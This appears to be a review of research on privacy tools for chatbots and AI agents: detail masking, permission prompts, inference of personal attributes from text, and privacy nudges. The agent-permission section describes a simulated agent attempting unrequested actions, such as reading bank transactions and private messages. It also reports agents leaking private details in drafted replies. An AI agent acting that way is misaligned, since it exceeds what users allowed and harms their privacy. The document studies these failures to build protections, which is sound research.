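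How much lost detail matters depends on the research. A study of how people feel about using AI in job interviews doesn't need the university's name, but for a study of how hiring differs between regions the location is essential, and "a major city" would not help much. Placeholders at least show readers that something is missing, which they couldn't tell if someone had deleted the sentence.

### Editing after the chatbot has the text

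OpenAI's models wrote the chatbot's questions, so participants' answers had already gone to OpenAI before the first suggestion appeared. EDIT then sent the conversation to OpenAI again so that the detector could search it. The researchers' own server also saved copies of interviews in progress, in case it had to restart. Masking a name in the transcript did not remove it from any of these copies.

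The researchers told participants that OpenAI would not train on their answers and would keep them for at most 30 days. These terms applied because the researchers used the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers. OpenAI does not train on data sent that way unless the customer opts in, but it keeps logs to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. ChatGPT's free and personal plans offer weaker protection by default.

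EDIT therefore acts too late to affect what the chatbot receives, whereas Nezhad and colleagues' panel acts before the user sends the message. The 41.2% for EDIT describes what the researchers would keep if they stored only the edited transcripts. In this experiment, they kept both versions to measure the change.

Editing afterwards is still worthwhile when the main concern is who will see the text later. Anthropic runs a research chatbot, Anthropic Interviewer, for users of its Claude apps. Depending on what participants choose during the session, Anthropic may publish their de-identified responses or share session data with outside researchers and journalists. Participants who could mask an employer's name before submitting would have some protection from those readers, but not from Anthropic, which collects account data along with the responses.

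Compared with a warning before each message, editing after the conversation makes it easier to notice a combination of details that built up over several answers, because the participant sees the whole conversation at once. It also doesn't interrupt the conversation. The researchers chose this timing partly to avoid influencing what people said during the interview. They suggest that future studies compare it with reminders during the chat, which might take effect sooner but make people reluctant to talk.

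### Would people do the same in ordinary chats?

EDIT's participants faced almost no trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The interview was over, the chatbot would give no more answers, and the $4 did not depend on what they left in. In ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT about a lease, masking details may make the answer worse. For this reason alone, people would probably accept fewer suggestions than they did in the experiment.

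The reason people included the details also matters. EDIT's participants mentioned their professor because the chatbot asked, and did not need to do so for any purpose of their own. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical problem includes their age and diagnosis because they expect these to improve the advice. Rescriber's participants masked few details in their own prompts, which is weak evidence that people keep details they chose to include.

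The experiment also differs from ordinary use in how much attention people can spare. EDIT's participants had nothing left to do but review the transcript, and they did it once. In ordinary use, a suggestion arrives while someone is busy with a task, perhaps several times a day. Two students found the privacy panel's interruptions tedious even in a single session.

The experiment may also understate how much people would mask in real use. Job history is only moderately sensitive, as Li, Xiao and Li acknowledge, and people might mask more when the subject is an illness or a debt. They might also make more effort if masking kept a detail from the company altogether, rather than only removing it from a transcript given to a university. The experiment tested one topic in one sitting, so it cannot show which of these differences would matter most.

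The finding should carry over best to situations that resemble the end of an interview, where the user already has what they wanted from the chatbot and is about to pass the conversation on. Examples include creating a share link and donating a chat history to researchers. The user can then mask a name without losing anything, and later readers see only the edited version. A natural next experiment would use real share links. Before the link goes live, half the users would see the conversation with details highlighted, and half would see it plain.

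## CLEAR, Casper and PrivWeb: explaining risks or masking automatically

The student panel, Rescriber and EDIT point out sensitive details and let the user decide what to mask. CLEAR also leaves any change to the user, but it explains the risks of sharing a detail. Casper replaces identifiers automatically. PrivWeb, which is for AI agents that browse the web on a user's behalf, hides most personal information by default and asks the user about the most sensitive kinds.

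### CLEAR: explaining the risk

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) began *CLEAR* by holding five design workshops with 16 people. Participants wanted to know what data a chatbot company accesses, who sees it, why, and how this could affect them.

CLEAR is designed to answer these questions before the user sends a message. Presidio, the older Microsoft detector that Rescriber's designers also tested, identifies the types of personal data in the draft. A language model then picks out the relevant passages of the provider's privacy policy and lists possible consequences. A pop-up names the detected data, and the user can click "Know more…" to see the passages and consequences.

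One workshop example was a resume summary ending in a phone number. According to the quoted policy passages, OpenAI collects contact details, may disclose them to vendors and may train on what users write. The listed risks were that a model could memorize the number, that the number could link the person to their other activities, and that advertisers could use it, although none of the quoted passages mentions advertising. In CLEAR, a language model writes the risks, so users may similarly be unable to tell a documented practice from a guess.

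CLEAR also can't explain the risks of details that Presidio misses, which made up about a third of the total in the Rescriber tests.

Chen and colleagues evaluated CLEAR in two small studies. Thirteen people used it with ChatGPT, and 15 used it with Gmail's Gemini assistant to summarize or answer emails. The researchers supplied the prompts and emails, and each person tried both CLEAR and an alternative. Participants found CLEAR easy to use and understood data practices and risks better with it. Most said they would delete the sensitive details or replace them with invented ones.

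Chen and colleagues describe this as improved privacy management, but it is only an intention, and they did not measure whether participants disclosed less. The gain in understanding is more convincing, because CLEAR shows people the few relevant sentences of a policy that most would never open. But people might not read even those sentences in daily use. Only two of the ten students opened the privacy panel's FAQs, and CLEAR's explanations are also behind a click.

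An explanation is also less useful when the user has few options. Someone who pastes an email into ChatGPT can remove a name first. In Gmail, Google already stores the email, so the user's main remaining choice is whether to let Gemini process it.

### Casper: replacing identifiers automatically

Chong, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Casper*, argue that people can't be expected to examine every prompt for sensitive details. Their Chrome extension for ChatGPT does it for them with three filters, all of which run on the user's computer:

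1. Pattern rules find phone numbers, card numbers and similar details, along with any words the user has added, such as their own name.
2. A small model finds names of people, places and organizations.
3. Llama 3 8B, the model in Rescriber's local version, checks whether the prompt concerns a sensitive topic, such as medicine or law.

Casper replaces each detail the first two filters find with a different invented substitute. This avoids the problem in the student panel, where every name became the same fake name. Like Rescriber, it can restore the originals in ChatGPT's reply.

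The third filter, for sensitive topics, only triggers a warning, because a message can reveal such a topic without containing any identifier to replace. Chong and colleagues give the example "I feel dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week", which reveals a pregnancy. Users have to dismiss the warning before sending the message. They can switch off alerts about identifiers but not those about topics, so someone who regularly asks about an illness could see the same warning many times a day.

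Casper's masking is also only partly automatic. Chrome did not allow the extension to change a message as it was sent, so users have to press Control-Enter to have it checked first. As with Rescriber, anyone who presses Enter out of habit sends the original message. Chong and colleagues suggest that Casper could block unchecked messages.

Casper's evaluation used 4,000 prompts written by GPT-4 Turbo and no human participants. Casper detected 98.5% of the prompts that contained a name, 96.6% of those on medical topics and 83.2% of those on legal topics. Most prompts were single short questions, which are much easier to check for sensitive information than a long document such as a nine-page lease. Casper took less than 2.5 seconds to check prompts of about a dozen words, but up to 22.5 seconds for prompts of about 750 words.

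Casper also flagged 13.3% of the prompts that were supposed to contain no names. Chong and colleagues consider such false alarms tolerable because Casper can restore the original words in the reply. Restoring them works only if the masked word doesn't affect the answer. Country names caused some of the false alarms, as in "What is the capital of France?", where a user choosing what to mask would have left "France" alone. If Casper replaced "France" with an invented name, ChatGPT would receive a different question, and restoring the word would not correct the answer.

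### PrivWeb: hiding personal information from an agent

Someone who wants receipts for their student fees can ask a web agent to fetch them. The agent opens the university's finance site, reads the pages and downloads the receipts. Everything on those pages can reach the company that runs the agent, including details the user never typed or noticed. This information isn't in a draft the user can check, so a warning before sending would not help.

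*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter between the browser and the AI agent. A language model on the user's computer searches each page for personal information, and PrivWeb removes what it finds before the agent receives the page. When it finds financial information, ID numbers, online identities or email addresses, it pauses the agent until the user clicks "Allow" or "Deny". It removes other types, such as names, addresses and health information, without pausing, and lists them in a side panel where the user can allow them.

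In a test on 107 recorded browsing sessions, PrivWeb's detector averaged 75% accuracy. It scored 100% for financial information but only 71% for online identities and 73% for ID numbers, which are among the types PrivWeb treats as most sensitive. If the detector misses one of these, PrivWeb neither hides it nor asks about it. Users can click on a missed detail to hide it, but participants rarely or never did. The researchers suggest this was because the existing protection was enough and constant monitoring was too demanding.

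Fourteen people, with an average age of 23, tested PrivWeb. Each completed six tasks, two with each of three versions: the full tool, one that showed notices but offered no control, and one with neither notices nor control. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Protection of personal and of unnecessary information | Full tool better than both other versions |
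| Reduction in privacy concerns | Full tool better than the version with neither |
| Frustration | Full tool better than notices alone |
| Trust | Differed between versions |
| Mental demand, effort and three other measures of workload | No significant difference |
| Perceived control, user experience and willingness to use | No significant difference |

Thirteen of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it reduced cognitive effort, but the ratings don't support this, since neither effort nor mental demand differed significantly. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a real increase in either. One participant said that if he had to supervise the agent constantly, he "might as well do it" himself.

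The study shows that people felt better protected, but it didn't measure how much personal information reached the agent with each version. The researchers also don't report how often participants clicked "Allow", though one participant said he would allow anything the task required.

### Notices without control

The version with notices alone made some participants anxious. It told them the agent was about to use private information but gave them no way to stop it. One participant said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all."

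Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness without control is worse than no awareness. The interviews suggest this, but the ratings are weaker evidence. Participants found notices alone significantly more frustrating than the full tool, but the researchers report no significant difference between notices alone and no notices. The study therefore shows that notices are less frustrating when people can act on them, but not that people are generally better off with no notices than with notices alone.

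It also can't show whether people valued the choice or the protection, because no version masked information silently. If one had, and participants had rated it as highly as the full tool, most of the tool's questions would have been unnecessary.

### Asking every time

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people protect themselves when an agent asks permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Two of the seven involved reading private information: recent bank transactions and private messages.

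One group approved or denied every action. The second group approved or denied only the actions that a language model had flagged in advance, and it had flagged all seven unrequested ones. The third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
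| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Participants whose agent read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| Participants whose agent read private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |

Asking about everything took the most time, and about a third of that group still let the agent read private messages it had not been told to read. These participants had no real bank account or messages at stake, so they might guard their own more carefully.

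People who set their own rules blocked the least. The difference between them and people who had to approve every action was too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between them and the second group was less certain. Some people joined the rules group later without random assignment, but Yan found a similar result after excluding them.

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". For private information, 23 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". "Never" would have blocked both attempts to read private data without stopping any requested action, but participants couldn't know this when they set the rule. Some also changed their minds. In 56 cases, the agent asked under an "ask" rule to take an action that the participant had said beforehand it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

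Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so these ratings were a poor measure of actual protection, as with Rescriber and EDIT.

### Asking only when something looks sensitive

Participants in Yan's second group answered just over half as many questions as those asked to approve everything, but blocked nearly as many unrequested actions. Asking users selectively may therefore save them a lot of attention with little loss of protection, provided that the software asks at the right moments.

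In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent wrote messages for 450 people. One version of the agent asked for approval before every message, another asked only when a detector found sensitive information, and a third never asked. Among participants whose agent had access to everything they wanted kept private, 62% with the first version recognized that the agent had revealed some of this information, compared with 68% with the second and 58% with the third.

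The researchers conclude that selective asking helps people identify leaks, but these percentages correspond to 31, 34 and 29 people in groups of 50, so chance could easily explain the differences. They have stronger evidence that people felt more in control when the agent asked selectively than when they had to approve every message, a difference that was statistically significant. However, the detector found only 84% of the messages with sensitive information, and the agent would send the rest without asking.

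People may also approve a well-written message that includes details they would have left out themselves. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants wrote a reply using invented personal data and then compared it with an agent's version. Many preferred the agent's reply, or considered both good, even when the agent's leaked more. As a result, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to 55.0%.

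Longer use could weaken oversight further. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on fatigue and available time, as well as trust and apparent risk.

### What to mask, ask about or explain

No study has compared explaining, automatic masking and asking directly, but the lease from the first section illustrates how much the choice could matter. If a tool detected 80% of its 87 sensitive details and masked them all, about 17 would remain. If users masked only half of what the tool flagged, about 52 would remain, or about 44 if the tool detected every detail. Automatic masking can therefore reduce disclosure more than improving detection does.

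The best approach probably depends on what the user is disclosing. A chatbot rarely needs a Social Security number, so a tool could mask it automatically and let the user restore it. A place, an age or a diagnosis often affects the answer, so it is worth interrupting the user to ask before masking it. Explanations are most useful for messages like the one about the tenth week of pregnancy, where masking would remove the question itself and the user has to decide whether to ask it.

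Agents complicate this division because they sometimes need the most sensitive details, such as a card number to pay for a ticket. PrivWeb therefore asks the user about financial information instead of always withholding it. But this leaves the most consequential decisions to the user, and in Yan's simulation many people let the agent read bank transactions it did not need for its task.

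## Does rewriting a prompt protect the writer? Tests of inference and answer quality

Masking hides details the user typed, but a reader can still infer facts the user never stated. Whether rewriting a prompt is worthwhile therefore depends on what the new version reveals and how well the chatbot can help with it.

### A message with no names

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a message whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and crowds at the Mall before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also mentions paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea, and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details suggest that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old, even though the message contains no name, address or date of birth.

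Roundabouts, malls, Maghrib and karak all suggest the Gulf, and the Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. The age estimate assumes the writer was 12 to 17 in 2010, and so would be 28 to 33 in 2026. A language model can make these inferences without a database of residents because it has learned from its training text which words go with which places, ages and jobs. Each clue makes some possibilities more likely than others, but the result is still a guess. Other Gulf cities have industrial areas, and a schoolchild who was seven in 2010 would be 23 in 2026.

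A detector that looks for names and numbers would flag nothing in this message. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, argue that such detectors are fundamentally insufficient for this reason. People can make the same inferences, but Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that language models made them at about a hundredth of the cost and in far less time. That makes it practical to search large numbers of messages for such clues.

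Models can draw fairly accurate inferences about people from their real chats. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. Participants rated 77% as accurate, though this figure may be too high because people readily accept vague statements about themselves. Some inferences were wrong. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the model treated it as a description of the participant. Most participants were comfortable with most of the inferences, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

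### What people think a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can recognize and remove such clues. They surveyed 240 US adults on Prolific, 78% of whom used a chatbot at least a few times a week. The researchers chose 32 short comments from a public collection of synthetic posts. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes: age, sex, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation or relationship status. In one, a taxi driver who has just turned 30 writes that "folks respected me driving them around more".

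After a practice example, each participant saw four comments, each revealing a different attribute. They rated how likely a chatbot was to infer each of the eight attributes from each comment. The researchers then told them which attribute the chatbot could infer and asked how concerned they were. Finally, participants tried to rewrite the comment to hide that attribute without changing the meaning.

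Participants rated the correct attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five options counted as correct. Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. 8% recognized the attribute in all four comments, and 14% recognized none.

This score doesn't penalize false alarms, so someone who rated everything "likely" would get 100%. A second score, from 0 to 1, gives half its weight to ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged 0.58, which Wang and colleagues compare with 0.40 for random answers. But a participant who rated everything "unlikely" without reading the comments would score 0.50, so 0.58 is a modest result.

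Some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable, however. When a comment revealed a place of birth, many participants thought it also revealed the writer's current location. Another comment mentioned an MBA, which is a clue to income as well as education, but only education counted as correct.

Once participants knew what the model could infer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% were not concerned about any. They might have been more concerned if the comments had been their own.

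### How often rewriting blocked the inference

Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could still infer the attribute from the participants' rewrites. They also tested rewrites by Rescriber and by ChatGPT, which received the same comment and attribute as the participants.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 27.6% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
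| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, generalizing | 12.0% |

Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to mask. They are consistent with six and three successes out of 25 comments, which would be about 19% and 9% of all 32. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Rescriber's designers built it to mask explicit details, not to prevent inference. The result shows that masking explicit details gives little protection against inference, at least for comments chosen because they contain indirect clues.

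ChatGPT's lead over the participants is uncertain because the researchers used only 32 different comments. ChatGPT also seems to have done the guessing, since the paper quotes its reasoning. It may be good at removing the clues it uses itself, while another model might use different ones.

In everyday use, people would probably succeed less than 28% of the time, because nobody would tell them which attribute to hide. If participants had tried to hide only the attributes they recognized, with the same success rate, they would have blocked about 13% of the inferences (0.48 × 0.276). This estimate is rough, since people who recognize a clue are probably better at removing it.

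The study may also exaggerate how much real messages reveal. One comment reads "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!", and guessing that its author is single counts as correct because the collection assigns that status to an invented author. Plenty of married people could write the same thing, so a model that made such guesses about real people would often be wrong.

### Removing the clue instead of rewording it

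Wang and colleagues classified 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy, and some rewrites used more than one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Blocked the inference | Estimated success among all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 27 (36%) | 18% |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 26 (63%) | 40% |
| Generalizing | 24 | 16 (67%) | 43% |
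| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 (71%) | 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 12 | 7 (58%) | 35% |

The percentages in the third column are too high to compare with the overall 28%, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. The last column corrects for this by giving successes less weight and failures more. The correction is approximate, but the strategies rank in the same order in both columns. Paraphrasing was clearly the least effective, but the differences between the other strategies are based on only a few rewrites.

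Paraphrasing often failed because it kept the clue. In a taxi driver's comment, one participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still inferred the occupation. ChatGPT removed the reference to driving, which prevented the inference. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's royal palace, ChatGPT wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to identify Munich. A participant hid the city by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

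Generalizing therefore works only if it makes the revealing detail vague enough. Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married. The placeholder [NAME1] prevented the guess. People who generalized may have succeeded more often because they had already recognized the clue, so telling everyone to generalize might not help as much as the table suggests.

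A successful rewrite can also lose the point of the message. One participant hid a writer's age by reducing a complaint about crowded "hidden" spots downtown to the remark that people on social media know a lot of places. Most successful rewrites stayed close to the original on an automatic measure of similarity, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people can often remove the risk with little loss of meaning. But the comments weren't requests to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether similar rewrites would get answers as good as the original wording would.

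### Searching for the least information a chatbot needs

The program that Zhou and colleagues wrote for *Operationalizing Data Minimization* looks for the most heavily masked prompt that still gets an acceptable answer. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o finds the sensitive details in a prompt. The program can keep each detail, generalize it or replace it with a placeholder.
2. The program masks each detail on its own, in both ways. If the answer becomes unacceptable both times, that detail has to stay.
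3. The program masks all the other details as heavily as possible and tests the answer.
4. If the answer fails, the program creates new versions that each reveal one detail a little more. It tests the most private version first and repeats this step until an answer passes.

The number of possible versions grows from 9 for two details to 243 for five (3ⁿ for n details). A second model decides which of two versions is more private. It agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other.

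For instance, someone flying from Boston to Rio on April 26 asks a chatbot for an itinerary. In the minimized prompt on Zhou and colleagues' slides, the traveler leaves from "a city in the US" in late April. Rio stays because the chatbot can't plan the trip without it.

The researchers ran the search on nine models, using 315 real messages that each contained at least three kinds of personal detail. This table shows six of the models.

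| Model answering the prompt | Placeholder was enough | Generalizing was enough | Detail had to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models need fewer personal details, which is true at the extremes but less consistent in between. Exaone needed more details than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The very low figure for the smallest model may mainly reflect poor performance on any unusual prompt.

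Whether a placeholder works also depends on the kind of detail it replaces. Across the two collections of real messages, GPT-5 could work with placeholders for about 92% of names and 95% of organizations, but only 76% of places and 83% of dates and times. This is to be expected, since a chatbot can draft a letter without the recipient's real name but needs to know the location to recommend restaurants.

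These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The program put the original details back into the reply before GPT-4o judged it, so the figures don't apply to someone who deletes details by hand. GPT-4o checked only whether the reply covered the user's main points, not whether it was as good as the original. Because the search stopped at the first version that passed, a single mistaken pass could make a heavily masked prompt look adequate.

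The researchers also tested medical and legal exam questions, where GPT-5 could do without an even larger share of the details, with placeholders replacing 97% of them. This evidence is weaker. GPT-5 still chose the right answers to the medical questions after placeholders had replaced 95% of the health details, which suggests that it may have recognized the questions from its training, a possibility Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times, which favored easy or familiar ones.

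### When keeping a detail improves the answer

Many users keep details in their prompts because they expect a worse answer without them. The results for GPT-5 suggest that they are often wrong about names and organizations, provided a tool restores these in the reply. They are more likely to be right when a good answer depends on the detail. *Prεεmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a named 50-year-old who earns $500,000 a year and needs a retirement plan. The plan depends on the person's age and salary but not on their name.

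Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, examined how the loss in answer quality depends on the task. They used 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had a scoring model rate Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they did not restore what they had removed in these tests.

| What the user wanted | Information removed | Change in score |
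|---|---|---|
| A task carried out | Social relationships | −14.25 |
| A personal conversation | Health | −5.78 |
| A personal conversation | Social relationships | −2.07 |
| A task carried out | Health | +0.19 |
| Information | Finances | +0.56 |

The score has no natural unit, so the table shows which losses were larger but not how much a user would notice. Liu and colleagues interpret the small gains as a sign that irrelevant details distract the model. Because these gains are so small and reported without margins of error, it is safer to treat them as no difference. Either way, people probably gain nothing by leaving irrelevant health or financial details in a prompt.

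When users wanted a task carried out, replacing health information with invented facts produced replies that scored about 14 points lower than removing it did, presumably because the model solved a problem the user didn't have. In personal conversations, replies scored slightly higher with invented health details than with none, perhaps because the details gave the model something to respond to sympathetically.

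Users also have more reason to expect a worse answer with weaker models and simpler tools. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small local model answered prompts with and without placeholders, and judge models preferred the replies to the original prompts 75% to 80% of the time. This is compatible with the GPT-5 results, since a judge can prefer one reply even when both are acceptable, and each test covered at most 50 prompts.

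Neither users nor models can easily predict which details matter. When GPT-5 had to choose what to mask, it used placeholders for only 14% of the details in one collection of real messages, although the search had found that 83% could be replaced. A simple alternative is to send the masked version first and add a detail only if the answer is too general. This may require an extra message, but users can't take back details they have already sent.

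### Hiding identifiers and preventing inference

Zhou and colleagues also asked two other models to recover the masked information, and the results seem to contradict *Beyond PII*. In one collection, the models' first guess at a name was correct 90% of the time before masking and never afterwards. For occupations, the rate fell from 85% to 8%.

The two studies defined a successful guess differently. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could recover the exact words of the original prompt, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it could infer a fact about the writer. If a prompt hints at the writer's occupation without naming it, Zhou and colleagues' test would show no leak because there is no occupation word to recover, but a model might still work out the occupation.

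The number of masked identifiers therefore doesn't measure protection against inference. The message from Doha contains no name or number to mask, yet it reveals a city. Someone could also mask a dozen names in an email thread without changing what a model infers about their own job. In the EDIT experiment, PII fell by 41%, but the researchers did not test what a model could still infer from the edited transcripts.

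Removing identifiers is still worthwhile, because some readers of a prompt don't already know who wrote it. A chatbot provider usually knows from the account, so masking a name in the prompt doesn't hide the user's identity from it. The provider can learn more about that person through inference, which matters now that OpenAI has introduced advertising based on conversations. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated their comfort with inferences about them on a five-point scale, averaging 3.75 when the chatbot used the inferences but only 2.58 when advertisers did.

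Someone who finds a leaked chat, by contrast, may not know who wrote it. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 report that 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok had become accessible through Google. If the users had masked their names, nobody could have found their chats by searching for those names. Masking a Social Security number likewise keeps a thief from using it. If the chat still reveals that the writer is about 30 and lives in Doha, that description fits a great many people. Masking also protects other people, such as a landlord whose phone number appears in a lease.

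This protection weakens as the remaining clues become more specific. In *AgentDoxx*, AI models identified people from detailed interviews despite the masking. To protect a message that detailed, the writer would also have to remove or blur unusual combinations of facts, which current PII detectors aren't designed to find.

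## Privacy nudges in daily use: field trials on phones, social networks and at work

A privacy tool that works in a one-hour session may stop working once people have seen it many times. None of the studies of the student panel, Rescriber, EDIT, CLEAR or PrivWeb followed people through weeks of their ordinary chats. Older research on privacy nudges did follow people through weeks of ordinary phone and social network use. A nudge steers people toward a choice, for example with a reminder or a short delay, without taking any option away.

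### A daily message about what apps had collected

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, ran a 22-day trial of nudges on the phones of 23 Android users. For the first week, the researchers only recorded how often apps accessed personal data. They then gave participants AppOps, a permission manager that can block an app's access to location, contacts and other data, and announced it by email and text message. For the last eight days, they also sent one full-screen nudge a day at a random time.

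Each nudge covered location, contacts, calendar or call logs. It showed how many apps had accessed that data and how many times, and named three of the apps. Participants could open AppOps, view a detailed report or choose to keep sharing.

| | AppOps alone (7 days) | AppOps and nudges (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened AppOps | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Participants who restricted a permission | 15 | 16 |
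| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |

Participants had presumably already blocked the apps that bothered them most before the nudges began, so the lower total in the last row doesn't mean that the nudges achieved less than AppOps alone. Interest in AppOps was also fading by then. On the tenth day of the study 39% of participants opened it, but no more than 22% did on any of the next few days. Once the nudges started, five people restricted something for the first time. Participants made 95 of the 122 restrictions within ten minutes of opening AppOps from a nudge.

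This is stronger evidence than most chatbot studies offer, because the researchers recorded protective actions on people's own phones. But every participant received the nudges for eight days after the week without them, so there was no control group to show what people would have done in those eight days anyway. The sample was small, partly because an Android update removed AppOps during recruitment, and some participants missed some of their nudges because of connection problems.

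Most nudges did not directly lead participants to restrict a permission. Participants opened AppOps in response to 53 of the 125 nudges (42%), but restricted a permission after only 17 (14%). They ignored 41 and chose to keep sharing after 31. Choosing to keep sharing didn't always mean they were happy to share. One woman chose it because she was at work and had no time, and said she would otherwise have changed her settings. Another participant was out running when a nudge covered his running app, and he dismissed it before he understood it.

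Nudges were also less effective the second time. Participants saw 41 of the nudges again four days after the first showing. They opened AppOps after 23 of the first showings (56%) but only 11 of the second (27%). Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that people's preferences hadn't changed in four days, so they had nothing new to decide.

The second nudge may also have failed partly because it showed a smaller number. The first nudge counted every access since the study began, at least two weeks earlier, while the second counted only the last four days. Participants were more likely to open AppOps when the number was high, and one was shocked to read "4182 [times]". The trial can't separate this effect from that of fading attention, and the researchers leave open whether the nudges would have kept working.

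### Faces and delays on Facebook

Phone permissions concern data that apps collect in the background. Writing a Facebook post is closer to writing to a chatbot, because the user types the information and decides when to send it. *Facebook Regrets to Privacy Nudges* (2013) describes a three-week pilot with 21 Facebook users, who each installed a browser extension that recorded their posts. After about 11 days, the extension began to show each person one of three nudges:

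- Five profile pictures, chosen at random from the people who would be able to see the post.
- A ten-second delay before the post appeared, with buttons to edit it, cancel it or post it immediately.
- The same delay with a verdict on the post's tone, such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative."

Some people changed what they posted. One woman canceled a snide remark after a colleague's face appeared below it. One man with the delay posted over seven fewer times a day, and instances of sensitive content in his posts fell from ten to none. But a fault in the extension had temporarily stopped some participants' posts from appearing, including his. "The application was eating my posts," he said, so it's unclear from his logs how much of the drop came from second thoughts. With about seven people per nudge, the researchers sensibly ran no statistical tests and claimed no causal effect.

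The feedback on tone was unpopular because the software scored individual words and missed sarcasm and context. One man responded to a warning about his language by swearing more. A woman said she paid attention to the feedback only the first few times.

The same team then ran a longer, six-week trial, published in 2014, in which 28 people used Facebook with a reminder of their audience and a delay before posting. The researchers concluded that audience reminders can prevent unintended disclosures without much burden, but that people could find the delay both helpful and annoying. They based this more on individual posts and participants' opinions than on a measured drop in disclosure. Cranor, one of the researchers, wrote in *Conducting Usable Security Studies* (2015) that a significant change in behavior was still difficult to measure with so few people.

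Regretted posts are also rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 28 people each post twice a day for three weeks and regret one post in 200. They would regret about six posts. A nudge that prevented half of those would prevent three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Later research is not necessarily larger. Ghosh (2021), in *Not all my friends are friends*, studied 35 people over six weeks to test reminders about who could see Facebook check-ins.

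Disclosure would be easier to measure in a chatbot trial. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in about a third of the messages they collected, so even a few dozen users would produce plenty of disclosures.

### Why repeated warnings lose their effect

Habituation is a decline in response to something a person encounters repeatedly. People stop reading a dialog box they have closed many times, much as they stop hearing a ticking clock. A habituated user may not take in the warning at all, which is different from deciding that it is wrong or unimportant.

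Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, measured habituation in two experiments. In the first, they used brain scans and eye tracking to track people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days, when participants saw no warnings. In the second, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded these warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

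Participants who saw warnings that kept changing in appearance also became less likely to heed them, but much more slowly, and they still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. A chatbot privacy tool could similarly vary the color, layout or position of its alerts. The partial recovery between days suggests that showing fewer alerts could also help, since someone who sends thirty messages a day, each with a flagged detail, gets little rest from them.

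Another approach is to make people engage with the important part of a warning before they can close it. Cranor describes an experiment in which 872 online workers dismissed as many pop-ups as they could before a timer ran out. At some point the text changed to say that pressing a different button would let them finish early. With an ordinary pop-up, 14% noticed immediately, compared with 73% when they had to type the key text to dismiss it. In a follow-up that varied the number of repetitions, people were less likely to follow the ordinary pop-up's instructions the more often they had seen it, but their response held steady when they had to type the text or move the mouse across it.

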